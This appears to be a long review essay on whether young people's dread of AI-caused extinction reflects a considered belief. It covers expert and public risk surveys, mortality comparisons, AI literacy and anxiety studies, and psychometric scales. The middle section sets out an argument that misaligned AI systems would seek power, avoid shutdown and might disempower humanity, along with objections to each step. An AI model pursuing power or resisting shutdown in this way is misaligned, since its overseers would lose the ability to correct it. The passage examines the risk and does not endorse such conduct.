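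Some researchers think the exercise was misguided. Tim van Erven, who took part and regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The organisers rebutted a different criticism, that only a handful of participants had answered such questions. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 97 percent answered one type of question that mentioned extinction and 95 percent the other, but this doesn't address van Erven's objection. *Why do Experts Disagree* raises another doubt, because many of the AI experts in its survey were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little about basic ideas in AI safety. Surveying only those who have studied safety closely could also bias the results, since people who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to take up that work.

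The newest panel figures are lower again, and depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a LEAP survey from May and June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. Assuming slow AI progress, the median expert put the chance at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. Assuming that AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures were 1, 5 and 10 percent.

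| Who answered | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Kestin and Soares) | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | The same | Median 10% |
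| Yampolskiy (*The AI Risk Spectrum*) | "Doom", loosely defined | 99.9% |
| LeCun (*Why do Experts Disagree*) | Existential catastrophe from AI | Effectively zero |

Forecasters on the website Metaculus give estimates similar to the panel's. As of March 2026, they put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, with AI responsible for about 3 percentage points of that, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

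More discussion doesn't seem to bring the two sides together. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt with 22 people. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question and, Karger told Rodriguez, came to understand each other's arguments but hardly changed their minds. The two groups were surprisingly close, though, when they considered a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, which included AI causing the population to fall by half or more. The concerned group put that chance at 40 percent and the sceptics at 30 percent.

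Much of their disagreement, then, is about when a catastrophe might happen. For a student, the timing is most of what matters, because a disaster in the year 2600 is no reason to doubt that she will live to graduate. A student who says "the experts think there's a real risk" and concludes that she will die young has not considered the timing.

Given this range, the size of a young person's estimate can't show whether it is considered. Serious forecasts support both 1 percent and 10 percent. Someone who says 95 percent can also name a few experts who agree, but she should be able to explain why she believes them over the rest.

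Experts treat a huge AI disaster as far less likely than a small one, but the public seems to separate the two much less, which does not look like judgment. The LEAP panel also estimated the chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public. The public thus thought a limited disaster much less likely than experts did, yet in 2023 its median estimate for extinction was three times the researchers'. The comparison is rough because the samples and years were different.

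### What a 10 percent chance would mean at twenty

It is hard to feel what 10 percent means without a comparison. Official statistics show that roughly 1 in 1,000 Americans in their twenties die each year from all causes, so a 20-year-old has about a 1 percent chance of dying before 30.

Suppose she also believes there is a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction in the same ten years. Her chance of surviving both dangers would be 0.99 × 0.90, or 0.891, so her chance of dying before 30 would be almost 11 percent. If she is right, AI is ten times as dangerous to her as car crashes, overdoses, suicide, murder and illness combined.

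Spread evenly over the decade, that risk comes to slightly more than 1 percent a year, which is about the chance that an American in their early sixties will die in a given year. People of that age think about death more often than students do. They may write a will, see a doctor about a pain they would once have ignored, or stop putting off a trip. Few lie awake over it most nights, and a friend would be concerned about one who did.

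If the student's worry matched her estimate, it might look something like that. She has reason to worry somewhat more, because she would lose perhaps sixty years of life where the older person would lose twenty, and everyone she loves would die too. A 10 percent chance of losing sixty years is an average loss of six years. Even so, the estimate alone doesn't explain constant dread. Leila's 10 percent covers the period to 2045, so it comes to only about half as much risk per year.

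The danger is smaller still on the LEAP panel's figures. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than a tenth of humanity. An average person's chance of dying in it would then be between about 0.5 percent, if it killed just over a tenth of humanity, and 5 percent, if it killed everyone. Someone who is 20 now has a 3 or 4 percent chance of dying from ordinary causes by 2050. So a young person who accepts the panel's median and expects rapid progress should think that AI may be as likely to kill them by then as all ordinary causes combined, but probably not much more likely. This comparison counts only deaths, so someone who fears a life under permanent AI control would have to add that risk.

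### Whether worry follows belief

Rethink Priorities designed its April 2023 poll partly to separate belief from feeling. Its researchers suspected that people who call themselves "very concerned" about extinction may mean that it would be terrible, that it is likely, or that they are anxious about it. So they asked separately how likely extinction was and how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. An estimated 72 percent of adults worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10 percent worried a lot or more.

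People who thought extinction within fifty years more likely tended to worry more, which fits the considered-belief explanation. But worry was more closely tied to whether people expected AI to do more harm than good overall. The researchers suggested that one reason may be that losing a job is easier to imagine than extinction. Another may be that answers to the broad question about harm reflect every complaint people have about AI. The question about worry also didn't mention extinction, so someone upset about deepfakes would have counted as worried.

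In the June poll, half of adults put the chance of extinction by 2100 at around 15 percent or more, yet 68 percent worried about AI only a little, if at all, so at least some people with high estimates must have been fairly calm. They may have meant their numbers as loosely as Khan meant 15 percent, or they may have believed them and not felt much. Because 2100 is so far off, the date could also have made them less worried, especially older people who expected to be dead by then.

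Both polls cover adults of all ages and are more than three years old. To study young people today, researchers would need to measure each person's estimated probability of catastrophe and their distress, then check whether the two rise together among people who are equally anxious about other things.

### Whether choices follow belief

Voters who expect extinction from AI rarely treat it as a leading political issue. In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of voters thought extinction from AI likely, and 25 percent of all voters thought so but left AI out of their top two issues. The remaining 2 percent or so, roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction, put AI in their top two, compared with 6 percent of voters overall. Rounding makes these figures imprecise, but belief in extinction seems to have made very little difference to people's priorities. The poll's published summary doesn't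 give results by age.

Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results for The Argument, think the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. They pointed out that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most present.

Campaigners have met the same indifference. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. When the team tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, extinction was the least effective theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the most effective. The team suggests that people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to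 relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. If people do push away the thought of death, a weak response to messages about extinction doesn't prove that they disbelieve them.

Behaviour is a fairer test if we judge it against how high a person's estimate is. At 10 percent, most plans still make sense. Money that a 20-year-old saves for retirement is worth about a tenth less to her on average, and a degree that was clearly worth having still is. A student can consistently give that estimate and stay enrolled or want children. At 80 or 90 percent within ten years, a long medical training or a pension would be much harder to justify.

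Blair, who left MIT because she thought extinction was the most likely outcome, fits this description well. Her case shows that the belief can change a young person's life, but not how often it does. Journalists have more reason to write about a student who leaves university over AI than about one who holds the same belief and stays. Students also leave for several reasons at once, such as an attractive job or a course they dislike.

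People who work on AI safety are a larger group, but no more typical. Trippenbach and colleagues, who include themselves in this group, say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them all to act, and they consider their community unusual for that reason. A survey of people in the field would overstate how often fear of AI changes careers, because people whose careers it changed are more likely to work there.

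To measure the effect, researchers would need a broad sample of students, whatever their beliefs about AI. They could record each student's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, then find out a year or two later who had switched degrees, dropped out, stopped saving or decided against children. Plenty of students do these things anyway, so researchers would have to check whether those with high estimates did them more often than similar students with low ones. It would also help to ask whether the students were worried about extinction or the job market, since fear of unemployment can just as easily make someone switch degrees.

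### Believing it and seeing nothing to do

People who do nothing about extinction may still sincerely expect it. A voter may name housing as her top issue because she thinks politicians can build houses but can't stop a worldwide race to develop AI. Hardly anyone names death as a political issue, though everyone expects to die eventually. SmarterArticles points out that 85 percent of chatbot users in the Yahoo News survey found them at least somewhat helpful, but using a chatbot doesn't show that a person's fear is fake, because one student giving up ChatGPT would not make humanity any safer.

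Belief does seem to matter more when acting on it requires no sacrifice, which gives this reply some support. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities found that people who thought extinction within fifty years more likely were also more likely to support a pause in some AI research. In the Politico poll of September 2026, 48 percent of Americans favoured pausing the development of more advanced AI and 31 percent wanted it to continue. Sputnik also reports that 43 percent would accept the United States falling behind other countries for the sake of safer systems, while 37 percent would take the risk to stay ahead. Respondents did not have to give anything up to express these views.

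The reply that believers feel helpless can excuse any behaviour. Researchers could test it by giving people something to do that might help, such as donating part of their survey payment to a safety group or choosing between two candidates who differ mainly on AI. If helplessness is holding believers back, they should take up the offer much more often than people who think the risk is tiny. If they don't, their stated belief probably had little effect on their behaviour.

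Helplessness also explains inaction better than it explains calm. Someone who expected to die within ten years and saw no way to prevent it would have more reason for distress than someone with a plan. Some people in that position make peace with it, and others avoid thinking about it. But when a student says that extinction is likely and then calmly chooses a pension fund, the simplest explanation is that the student answered "likely" without much thought.

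## Whether knowing the arguments raises or lowers the fear

If a student has a considered belief that AI will probably end humanity, she should be able to explain how she thinks it would happen, or say whom she trusts on the subject and why. But people can know a lot about AI and still be unable to do either.

### Four kinds of knowledge

How informed people feel is the easiest thing to measure, because a pollster only has to ask. Skill in using AI, by contrast, means being able to get useful work out of a chatbot and notice when it has made something up. Technical understanding means knowing how AI systems learn and why they fail. Knowing the arguments means being able to explain why some people expect a catastrophe and others don't.

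People's ratings of their own AI abilities are a poor guide to how they score on a test. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested 288 practising and trainee teachers in Taiwan on AI and asked them to rate their own abilities. The two scores were only weakly correlated, with some teachers clearly overestimating themselves and others underestimating themselves.

Technical experts may not know the arguments either. The case for catastrophe depends heavily on instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's survey of 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, found that 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by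 name.

### The main argument and the best objections

The best-known argument concerns AI systems that are very capable and have the wrong goals. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which Katja Grace and Nathan Young published in 2024, includes a short version. Slightly expanded, that version has five premises, and each faces a serious objection.

1. People will build AI that is better than the best humans at most mental work, including science and strategy. The main objection is that progress may stall, because today's methods lack something essential or because chips, electricity or good data run short.
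2. Some of this AI will act on its own, pursuing goals over weeks or months. Critics answer that AI is a tool with no aims of its own, and that companies could make most of their money from systems that do a task and stop.
3. Developers will not reliably give these systems goals that are compatible with human welfare. Against this, chatbots learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may pick up human values along with everything else. Developers can also test each system and fix its faults before they build a stronger one.
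4. Systems with the wrong goals will try to gain power and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. The best reply is that this applies to a system that pursues its goal without limit. One with modest aims, trained to accept correction, may have no use for power.
5. Some of these systems will succeed, and humanity will die out or permanently lose control. But a rogue system would have to beat human defenders and the AI working for them, in a world where factories and weapons take time to build. Large corporations already have more ability than any one person, and aims that can conflict with everyone else's, and they haven't taken over.

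Some of these objections have held up better than others. In Field's survey, published in early 2025, 42 percent of the experts agreed that AGI was too far away to worry about, and only 27 percent thought existing machine-learning methods could produce it. Kestin and Soares point out that AI has since become good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, over a decade earlier than forecasters expected, and that it increasingly works as an autonomous agent. The claim that AI only answers questions is now hard to defend. The dispute about goals is still open. Kestin raised the point about human writing with Soares at the Harvard talk where they ran their survey.

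The conclusion needs all five premises, so modest differences in confidence about each one have a large effect on the estimated risk. If someone gives each premise a 90 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance of catastrophe is about 59 percent. For someone who gives each premise 60 percent, it is about 8 percent. Both people find every premise more likely than not, but only the first should expect a catastrophe. Rejecting a premise doesn't bring the overall risk to zero, because this argument leaves out people who deliberately use AI as a weapon.

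Sceptics often attack a version of the argument that adds an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, challenges the chain from such an explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. The five premises above don't require an explosion, since AI could also become dangerous gradually. Doubts about the explosion mainly weaken the claim that a catastrophe is close, which matters a great deal to someone afraid of dying young.

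Another popular reply is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds this claim largely unsupported. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it in three experiments with 10,800 American and British adults and found no consistent sign of distraction. A real danger can also take attention away from other problems, so even if the claim were true, it would not refute any of the five premises, and a student who offers it as the best counterargument has not given one.

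A young person can know all this without knowing the jargon. The 15-year-old who commented on LessWrong gave evidence for the first premise by pointing to AI's rapid progress in mathematics, but did not explain why such systems would have bad goals.

### Whether people who know more worry less

Students who rate their AI knowledge and skills highly tend to be less anxious about AI. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How does artificial intelligence literacy affect university students' innovative behavior?*, surveyed 1,040 Chinese university students with an average age of almost 22. The correlation between AI literacy and AI anxiety was -0.32, so the two share about 10 percent of their variation.

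Studies of other students also find that higher AI literacy goes with lower AI anxiety, though the strength of the link varies. The correlation is -0.43 among 1,482 nursing students in *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students*, -0.32 among music students in *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, -0.25 among physiotherapy students in *Artificial intelligence literacy, rather than artificial intelligence anxiety*, and -0.18 among 335 trainee teachers in *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes*.

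These results are weak evidence about fear of AI catastrophe, because AI anxiety questionnaires mostly measure other worries, such as learning to use AI. Students who find AI easy to use have less reason to be nervous about learning it, and that alone could produce much of the correlation.

ZhuGe and Li (2026) found the opposite in *Dynamic pathways in the development of university students' AI literacy*. They surveyed 405 undergraduates aged 17 to 23, and the more anxious students rated their own literacy higher. The coefficient was 0.53, but the model also accounts for confidence and outside support, so it isn't directly comparable with the correlations above. The researchers also interviewed 15 students who were both anxious and knowledgeable, and found that they had turned their worry into a reason to study, so the worry may have come before the knowledge.

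The best evidence on school students suggests that those who know more about AI have fewer worries about it, and different ones. In *Artificial Intelligence Competence of K-12 Students Shapes Their AI Risk Perception*, Heilala, Sikström and colleagues (2025) surveyed 163 students aged about 16 to 19 at one Finnish school. The students rated their own skill with AI and ticked which of 14 concerns they had about using it for schoolwork. Extinction was not on the list. Students with lower skill scores ticked more concerns, especially about becoming less creative or less critical. Bias, inaccuracy and cheating were more central for those with higher scores. The groups were less different than they sound, because the dividing line was 17 points out of 20, and students could rate themselves four out of five on every question and still be in the lower group.

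Liking AI doesn't seem to protect teenagers from worrying about it. Sivenas (2025), in *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education*, studied 109 Greek 16-year-olds who took an eight-hour course using the chatbot. Their attitudes to AI and their anxiety about it were essentially uncorrelated, and they worried more about jobs than about learning to use AI. After seeing the chatbot make things up, many said they would use it only on subjects where they could check the answers. Learning about this fault changed how they planned to use the chatbot, which is a sensible response that doesn't require fear.

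Polls of adults measure how informed people feel. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University Poll found that 67 percent of Generation Z adults, then those born from 1997 to 2007, felt they knew a good amount or a great deal about AI, compared with 33 percent of baby boomers. The poll also asked all 1,562 adults whether AI would do more good or more harm:

| Self-rated knowledge of AI | More good in daily life | More harm in daily life | More harm in education |
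|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 58% | 31% | 40% |
| A good amount | 43% | 46% | 58% |
| Just some | 35% | 44% | 54% |
| Hardly anything | 20% | 51% | 53% |

Only people who felt they knew a great deal were much less likely to expect harm. They may be more optimistic for other reasons, since people in households earning over $200,000 a year were the most likely to say they knew a great deal and also the most hopeful about AI. Generation Z felt the best informed of any generation, but 64 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in education, the highest share in the poll.

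Technical training seems to raise concern about AI in some contexts and lower it in others. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, surveyed 139 people, mostly graduate students in technology and mostly under 25. Those who specialised in AI-related subjects were more concerned about risks the researchers named, such as bias or autonomous weapons. But when the researchers described ten uses of AI without naming the danger, the specialists saw less risk and were more willing to use them. They may have learned from their courses which risks they ought to mention.

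Field's experts are the only group here whose knowledge of the arguments was measured, and those who knew more were more concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15 percent agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only -0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it, which could explain part of the link between knowledge and concern.

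### Experiments with courses and arguments

Teaching teenagers about AI barely changes how they feel about it, at least when the teaching is general. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students*, surveyed pupils aged 12 to 17 before and after a one-day course on how AI works, its ethics, and either online safety or careers. Self-rated knowledge rose clearly, with an effect size of 0.45 on the same scale as a correlation. For worry about AI's effect on their jobs, the effect size was only 0.11, and their view of AI's effect on society didn't change significantly. The small change in job worry could be chance, because the researchers made fifteen such comparisons. They had 205 answers before the course and 163 after, and couldn't match them to individual pupils. The course didn't cover the argument that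 AI could cause human extinction.

Among the 89 adults Kestin and Soares tracked who heard that case at Harvard, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent after an hour of talk, two-sided conversation and questions. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

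We would expect this pattern if people were responding to arguments, because newcomers had the most to learn. But newcomers are also easier to sway, and they gained the most confidence too, after only one evening. The study had no comparison group, and the speaker helped write it. Nobody asked the audience whether they felt more afraid.

Random strangers were much harder to persuade. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, each participant in the main poll gave an estimate before and after reading one short argument. Most didn't change their answer, 20 percent raised it and 15 percent lowered it. In an earlier round, where objections appeared beneath each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate and only 7 raised it. People may have followed whatever they read last.

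The poll also included a fake argument that AI might threaten humanity, whose only point was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It did poorly at raising estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. One participant called an argument fairly compelling and then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero. These adults' estimates often had little to do with the arguments they read.

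Concern also moves only slightly. In *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, readers of the blog Slate Star Codex became half a point more concerned about AI risk on a ten-point scale after reading essays about it. In the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a disaster by about a quarter of a point out of five. Participants still thought immediate harms such as job losses and misinformation were more likely. In Field's survey, the experts hardly changed their views after a short reading, either a vivid story about the near future or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction.

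None of these studies shows how learning the arguments affects a young person's distress. To find out, researchers could randomly assign students to read the case for expecting an AI catastrophe, the case against, both, or something unrelated. A month later, they could measure how likely the students think a catastrophe is and how well they are sleeping.

If students' fear rests on a considered belief, it could rise or fall as they learn the arguments. If they became calmer after reading both sides, some of their fear probably rested on a mistake, but one they were able to correct. If they became more afraid, the arguments may have been better than they had assumed, or the reading itself may have been frightening. To tell which, researchers could compare a plain summary with a dramatic one that made the same points. If their fear stayed the same, the students might already have known the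 arguments, or their fear might never have depended on them.

### Relying on experts

Most people who believe that burning fossil fuels warms the planet couldn't explain the physics. They trust climate scientists, which is a good reason to believe it. A student can trust AI researchers in the same way, so her belief may be a considered one even if she can't state any of the premises behind it. For her trust to be informed, she needs some idea of who the experts are, what they claim and how much they agree, and she would have to change her mind if they changed theirs.

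Unlike climate scientists, who overwhelmingly agree on the cause of warming, AI experts disagree about catastrophe, so a student's answer depends on which of them she chooses to listen to. She may find the pessimists more honest if she is already frightened, or prefer LeCun if she wants to enjoy university.

Experts also disagree about which danger matters most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts chose the three areas of risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Only 27 percent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 24 percent chose the centralisation of power. A student who says that experts are worried about AI is right, but many of those experts may be worried about a different danger from the one she fears.

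Respected publications disagree as well. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that *Nature* told its readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". A *Washington Post* article quoted critics who thought the warnings sounded more like religion than research. A teenager who relied on either publication could reasonably have come away calm. But algorithms may select much of what many teenagers see about AI. Before the Australian course, 74 percent of the pupils told Bergh and colleagues that they got information about AI from social media, about twice the share who named teachers.

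Informed trust is still possible when experts disagree, but the disagreement limits what that trust can justify. Someone who trusts experts in general but can't judge between them should end up with an estimate well inside the range of their estimates, not certain of either doom or safety. Leila's 10 percent is about what this would produce, since it lies between the median and the average in the large 2023 survey of AI researchers.

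She could also try to work out which experts are better placed to know. Safety specialists know the arguments best, but they are more likely to have been worried from the start. Surveys of the wider field may also overstate worry. According to Scientific American, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought its questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the survey made researchers look more worried than they are. A student who knows about both problems has better grounds for trusting an expert than a student who has only counted famous names.

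There is slight evidence that ordinary people do defer to experts. Of the arguments that AI Impacts tested, the one from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. Participants read that experts give human extinction a substantial chance, for example 5 percent. A commenter pointed out that people may have moved towards that number, which was below the median starting estimate of 11 percent. They may have done so because they trusted the experts, or because people drift towards any number they have just read. Researchers could check by attributing the same 5 percent to a celebrity.

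*Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, lists warnings from prominent experts, media stories and imagined scenarios among the things that may strengthen fears about human survival. Because an expert's warning may itself strengthen fear, young people's response to a reassuring expert is a better test of whether they defer to experts.

### How to tell a reason from a slogan

Interviewers could ask a student who fears an AI catastrophe how it would happen, what the best argument against it is, and what would change her mind. "AI will get smarter than us and wipe us out" is a slogan because it doesn't explain why a smarter system would want to. A student who has thought about it might say that companies are training AI to work alone for long periods and can't yet check what goals it has picked up. She might add that the best objection is that AI learns from human writing and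 mostly does as it is told, and that she would worry less if researchers could reliably detect hidden goals. These answers would show that she has a reason for her fear, even if they were all wrong.

A student who relies on experts should be asked different questions, such as whom she trusts, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and which serious people disagree. Asking her to explain instrumental convergence would be as unfair as asking someone who accepts climate science to explain how carbon dioxide absorbs heat.

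Researchers should put the same questions to students who aren't worried. "We can just turn it off" is as much a slogan as the prediction of doom unless the student can explain why a capable system wouldn't prevent it. If calm students did no better than frightened ones, poor answers would reflect how people in general think about AI rather than anything particular to fear. Existing research doesn't examine both sides equally. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked people why they agreed or disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, but formally analysed only the answers of those who disagreed.

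Good answers wouldn't prove that a student's reasons came before her fear. She could have been anxious first, then read about AI and learned to defend the fear. To check, interviewers could return after something happens that she said would change her mind, or show her a relevant new result, and see whether her estimate of the risk and her distress both change.

The graders would also need to allow for unusual arguments. One reader of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* commented that they were concerned about AI, but that none of the ten arguments explained why very well. A grader using a checklist of the usual premises would have failed this reader, who may have had a better argument than any on the list.

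## How far general anxiety explains fear of AI

A student who defends her fear of AI with good arguments may have been afraid before she found them. If so, general anxiety may explain more of her fear than the arguments do. Researchers usually find that more anxious people also tend to fear AI more. But they have mostly studied fears about jobs, skills and humanlike robots, and seldom the fear that AI will end humanity.

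### How psychologists measure anxiety

The GAD-7 is one of the most widely used anxiety questionnaires. People report how often in the past two weeks they have had each of seven problems, such as feeling nervous, having trouble relaxing, or being afraid that something awful might happen. Each answer scores from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", so totals run from 0 to 21. According to *Anxiety, Psychological Resilience, and Physical Activity Among University Students*, a cutoff of 10 correctly identifies 89 percent of people with generalized anxiety disorder and 82 percent of those without it.

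Even so, most people who score 10 or more may not have the disorder. Suppose that 50 students out of 1,000 have it. About 45 of them would score 10 or more, but so would 171 of the other 950, so roughly four in five of the students with those scores would not have the disorder.

The GAD-7 also measures anxiety over the past fortnight. Psychologists distinguish state anxiety, which passes, from trait anxiety, which is a lasting tendency. A usually calm student can have high state anxiety during exams. Charles Spielberger's questionnaires, the best known for telling the two apart, have people rate how they generally feel for trait anxiety and how they feel now or have felt lately for state anxiety. The short state-anxiety version for adolescents in *The impact of internet adaptability on internet addiction* includes statements such as "I felt panicked inside." Personality researchers measure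 something close to trait anxiety under the name neuroticism, a tendency towards worry, low mood and other unpleasant emotions.

Researchers would need a trait measure to show that AI dread comes from a person's temperament, but most studies of this dread use the GAD-7 or a depression questionnaire. The GAD-7 can also pick up AI dread itself. A student whose only worry is extinction could truthfully answer that she is afraid nearly every day that something awful might happen, and her dread would then raise both her GAD-7 score and her AI dread score.

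### How anxiety could produce AI dread

Anxious people tend to rate bad events as more likely than calm people do, especially events that would happen to them. A bad mood can have the same effect on anyone. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky tested this in *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983). They had people read a short newspaper-style report and then estimate how often various misfortunes happen. Those who had read about a tragic death gave higher estimates than those who hadn't.

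In Johnson and Tversky's study, reading about a death raised people's estimates of all kinds of risks, including bankruptcy and divorce, which have nothing to do with dying. A happy story lowered their estimates. The researchers had expected a story to matter most for similar risks, so that a death from leukaemia would mainly raise estimates for cancer. The readers had learned nothing about most of the risks they rated, so the most likely explanation is that they judged them by how they felt.

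A student who is miserable after a breakup might therefore think an AI catastrophe more likely than she did last month, without having read anything about AI. But the experiment changed people's moods only briefly and concerned misfortunes that happen every day, so it doesn't show how much a lasting anxious temperament would raise someone's estimate of an event that has never happened.

Anxiety could also cause dread without changing how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is. *Intolerance of uncertainty* means reacting badly, in thought, feeling and behaviour, to not knowing what will happen. People who have a lot of it treat a possible bad event as a threat however unlikely it is, according to *Mediating effect of fear of happiness between intolerance of uncertainty and anxiety*. The usual questionnaire has twelve statements measuring two kinds of anxiety. Prospective anxiety is unease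 about what is coming ("Unforeseen events upset me greatly"), and inhibitory anxiety is freezing up ("When it's time to act, uncertainty paralyses me"). Both examples come from *Self-Concept Clarity and AI Anxiety in Graduate Students* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

For someone like this, learning that the risk is 1 percent rather than 10 may bring little relief, because 1 percent still isn't zero. AI catastrophe is also a particularly bad subject for such a person, because nobody can say that AI will definitely be safe, the experts contradict one another, and there is no date on which the answer will be known, as there is for a student afraid of failing an exam.

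Some evidence links intolerance of uncertainty to fear of AI in young adults. *From Locus of Control to Fear* (Kerbage, Akkari and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,849 people in Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Palestine, with an average age of 21. It measured fear with four statements about robots and AI, including "Robots that can make their own decisions and take their own actions." It also measured two kinds of intolerance of uncertainty, and people who scored higher on either kind tended to be more afraid.

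The researchers also looked at whether people felt in control of their own lives. Those who thought that fate or other people decided what happened to them tended to freeze up more when things were uncertain, and people who froze up more were more afraid of AI. But several of these indirect links were small. The participants passed the survey on to one another online, and three-quarters of them were women, so they may not be typical of young people in those countries. They answered in July 2023, when AI was far less capable. Fear of a machine that makes its own decisions is closer to fear of catastrophe than fear of a chatbot is, but it is still very different from expecting humanity to die out.

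### What the AI anxiety questionnaire covers

Most of the studies on this subject use the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, developed in Taiwan by Wang and Wang. It consists of 21 statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so totals run from 21 to 147. Hajek, Zwar and colleagues (2025), in *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*, print the full list. It has four parts, or subscales:

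| Subscale | Statements | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 8 | Learning to use AI, taking a course on it, reading the instructions, failing to keep up |
| Job replacement | 6 | AI or robots replacing people and their jobs; people becoming dependent, lazy or worse at reasoning |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | Misuse, unspecified problems, AI getting out of control and malfunctioning, robots becoming autonomous |
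| AI configuration | 3 | Finding humanlike AI, such as humanoid robots, eerie, intimidating or frightening |

Two of the 21 statements are about losing control of AI, and none is about extinction. Wang and Wang count the statement that AI may "replace humans" as a worry about jobs, though it could be read as a fear of extinction.

Those two statements have very little influence on the total. Someone terrified of losing control of AI could strongly agree with both, strongly disagree with everything else, and score only 33. That is less than half the average of 69.6 among the 3,270 German adults whom Hajek and colleagues surveyed, so this person would appear unusually relaxed. Someone who had never thought about losing control of AI could strongly disagree with those two, strongly agree with the other 19, and score 135. That would place them among the most anxious tenth of the Germans surveyed,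 who scored above about 112.

"Sociotechnical blindness" is an odd name for a set of fears, because it refers to overlooking how much AI depends on the people who build and run it. Using the term partly assumes that the fear is a misunderstanding. Other researchers describe the same four statements differently. *Born to Fear the Machine?* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) explains them as fears about losing control of AI. *Artificial intelligence anxiety, digital well-being, and future career concerns* (AL-Nasa'h, Al-Tarawneh and Alhwayan, 2026) renames all four parts of the questionnaire and lists one for worries about AI's effects on society. Readers who see only these labels could easily think that the studies were about different things.

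Some researchers leave these statements out. Sivenas's questionnaire for Greek 16-year-olds covered only learning and job replacement. The statement that AI might make us "even lazier" had the highest average, 4.46 out of 7, and the fear of becoming dependent on AI averaged 4.03. Both count towards the job replacement score, so part of what looked like worry about work was worry about becoming lazy or dependent.

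A different questionnaire, described in *The darker side of positive AI attitudes*, does mention extinction. People rate how much they agree with five statements, including "Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind." Researchers average that answer with those for "I fear artificial intelligence" and a prediction of job losses to get a single fear score. They could learn more by reporting the answers separately, because the statement about humankind measures a belief. Anyone who has already given this scale and the GAD-7 to the same students could quickly check whether the anxious ones are more likely to expect AI to destroy humanity.

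### AI anxiety, depression and temperament

The most detailed recent study of students is about depression. In *Depression and Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Among Chinese University Students*, Jin, Wu and Jin (2026) gave 1,610 students Wang and Wang's questionnaire and one on nine symptoms of depression, such as fatigue and poor concentration. They then drew a network of all 30 answers, in which a line connects two answers if they are still correlated after accounting for all the others.

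Fatigue was the symptom of depression with the strongest overall connection to AI anxiety, and the fear of falling behind was the AI fear with the strongest overall connection to depression. This is plausible, since a student who is always tired has good reason to doubt that she can keep up with anything.

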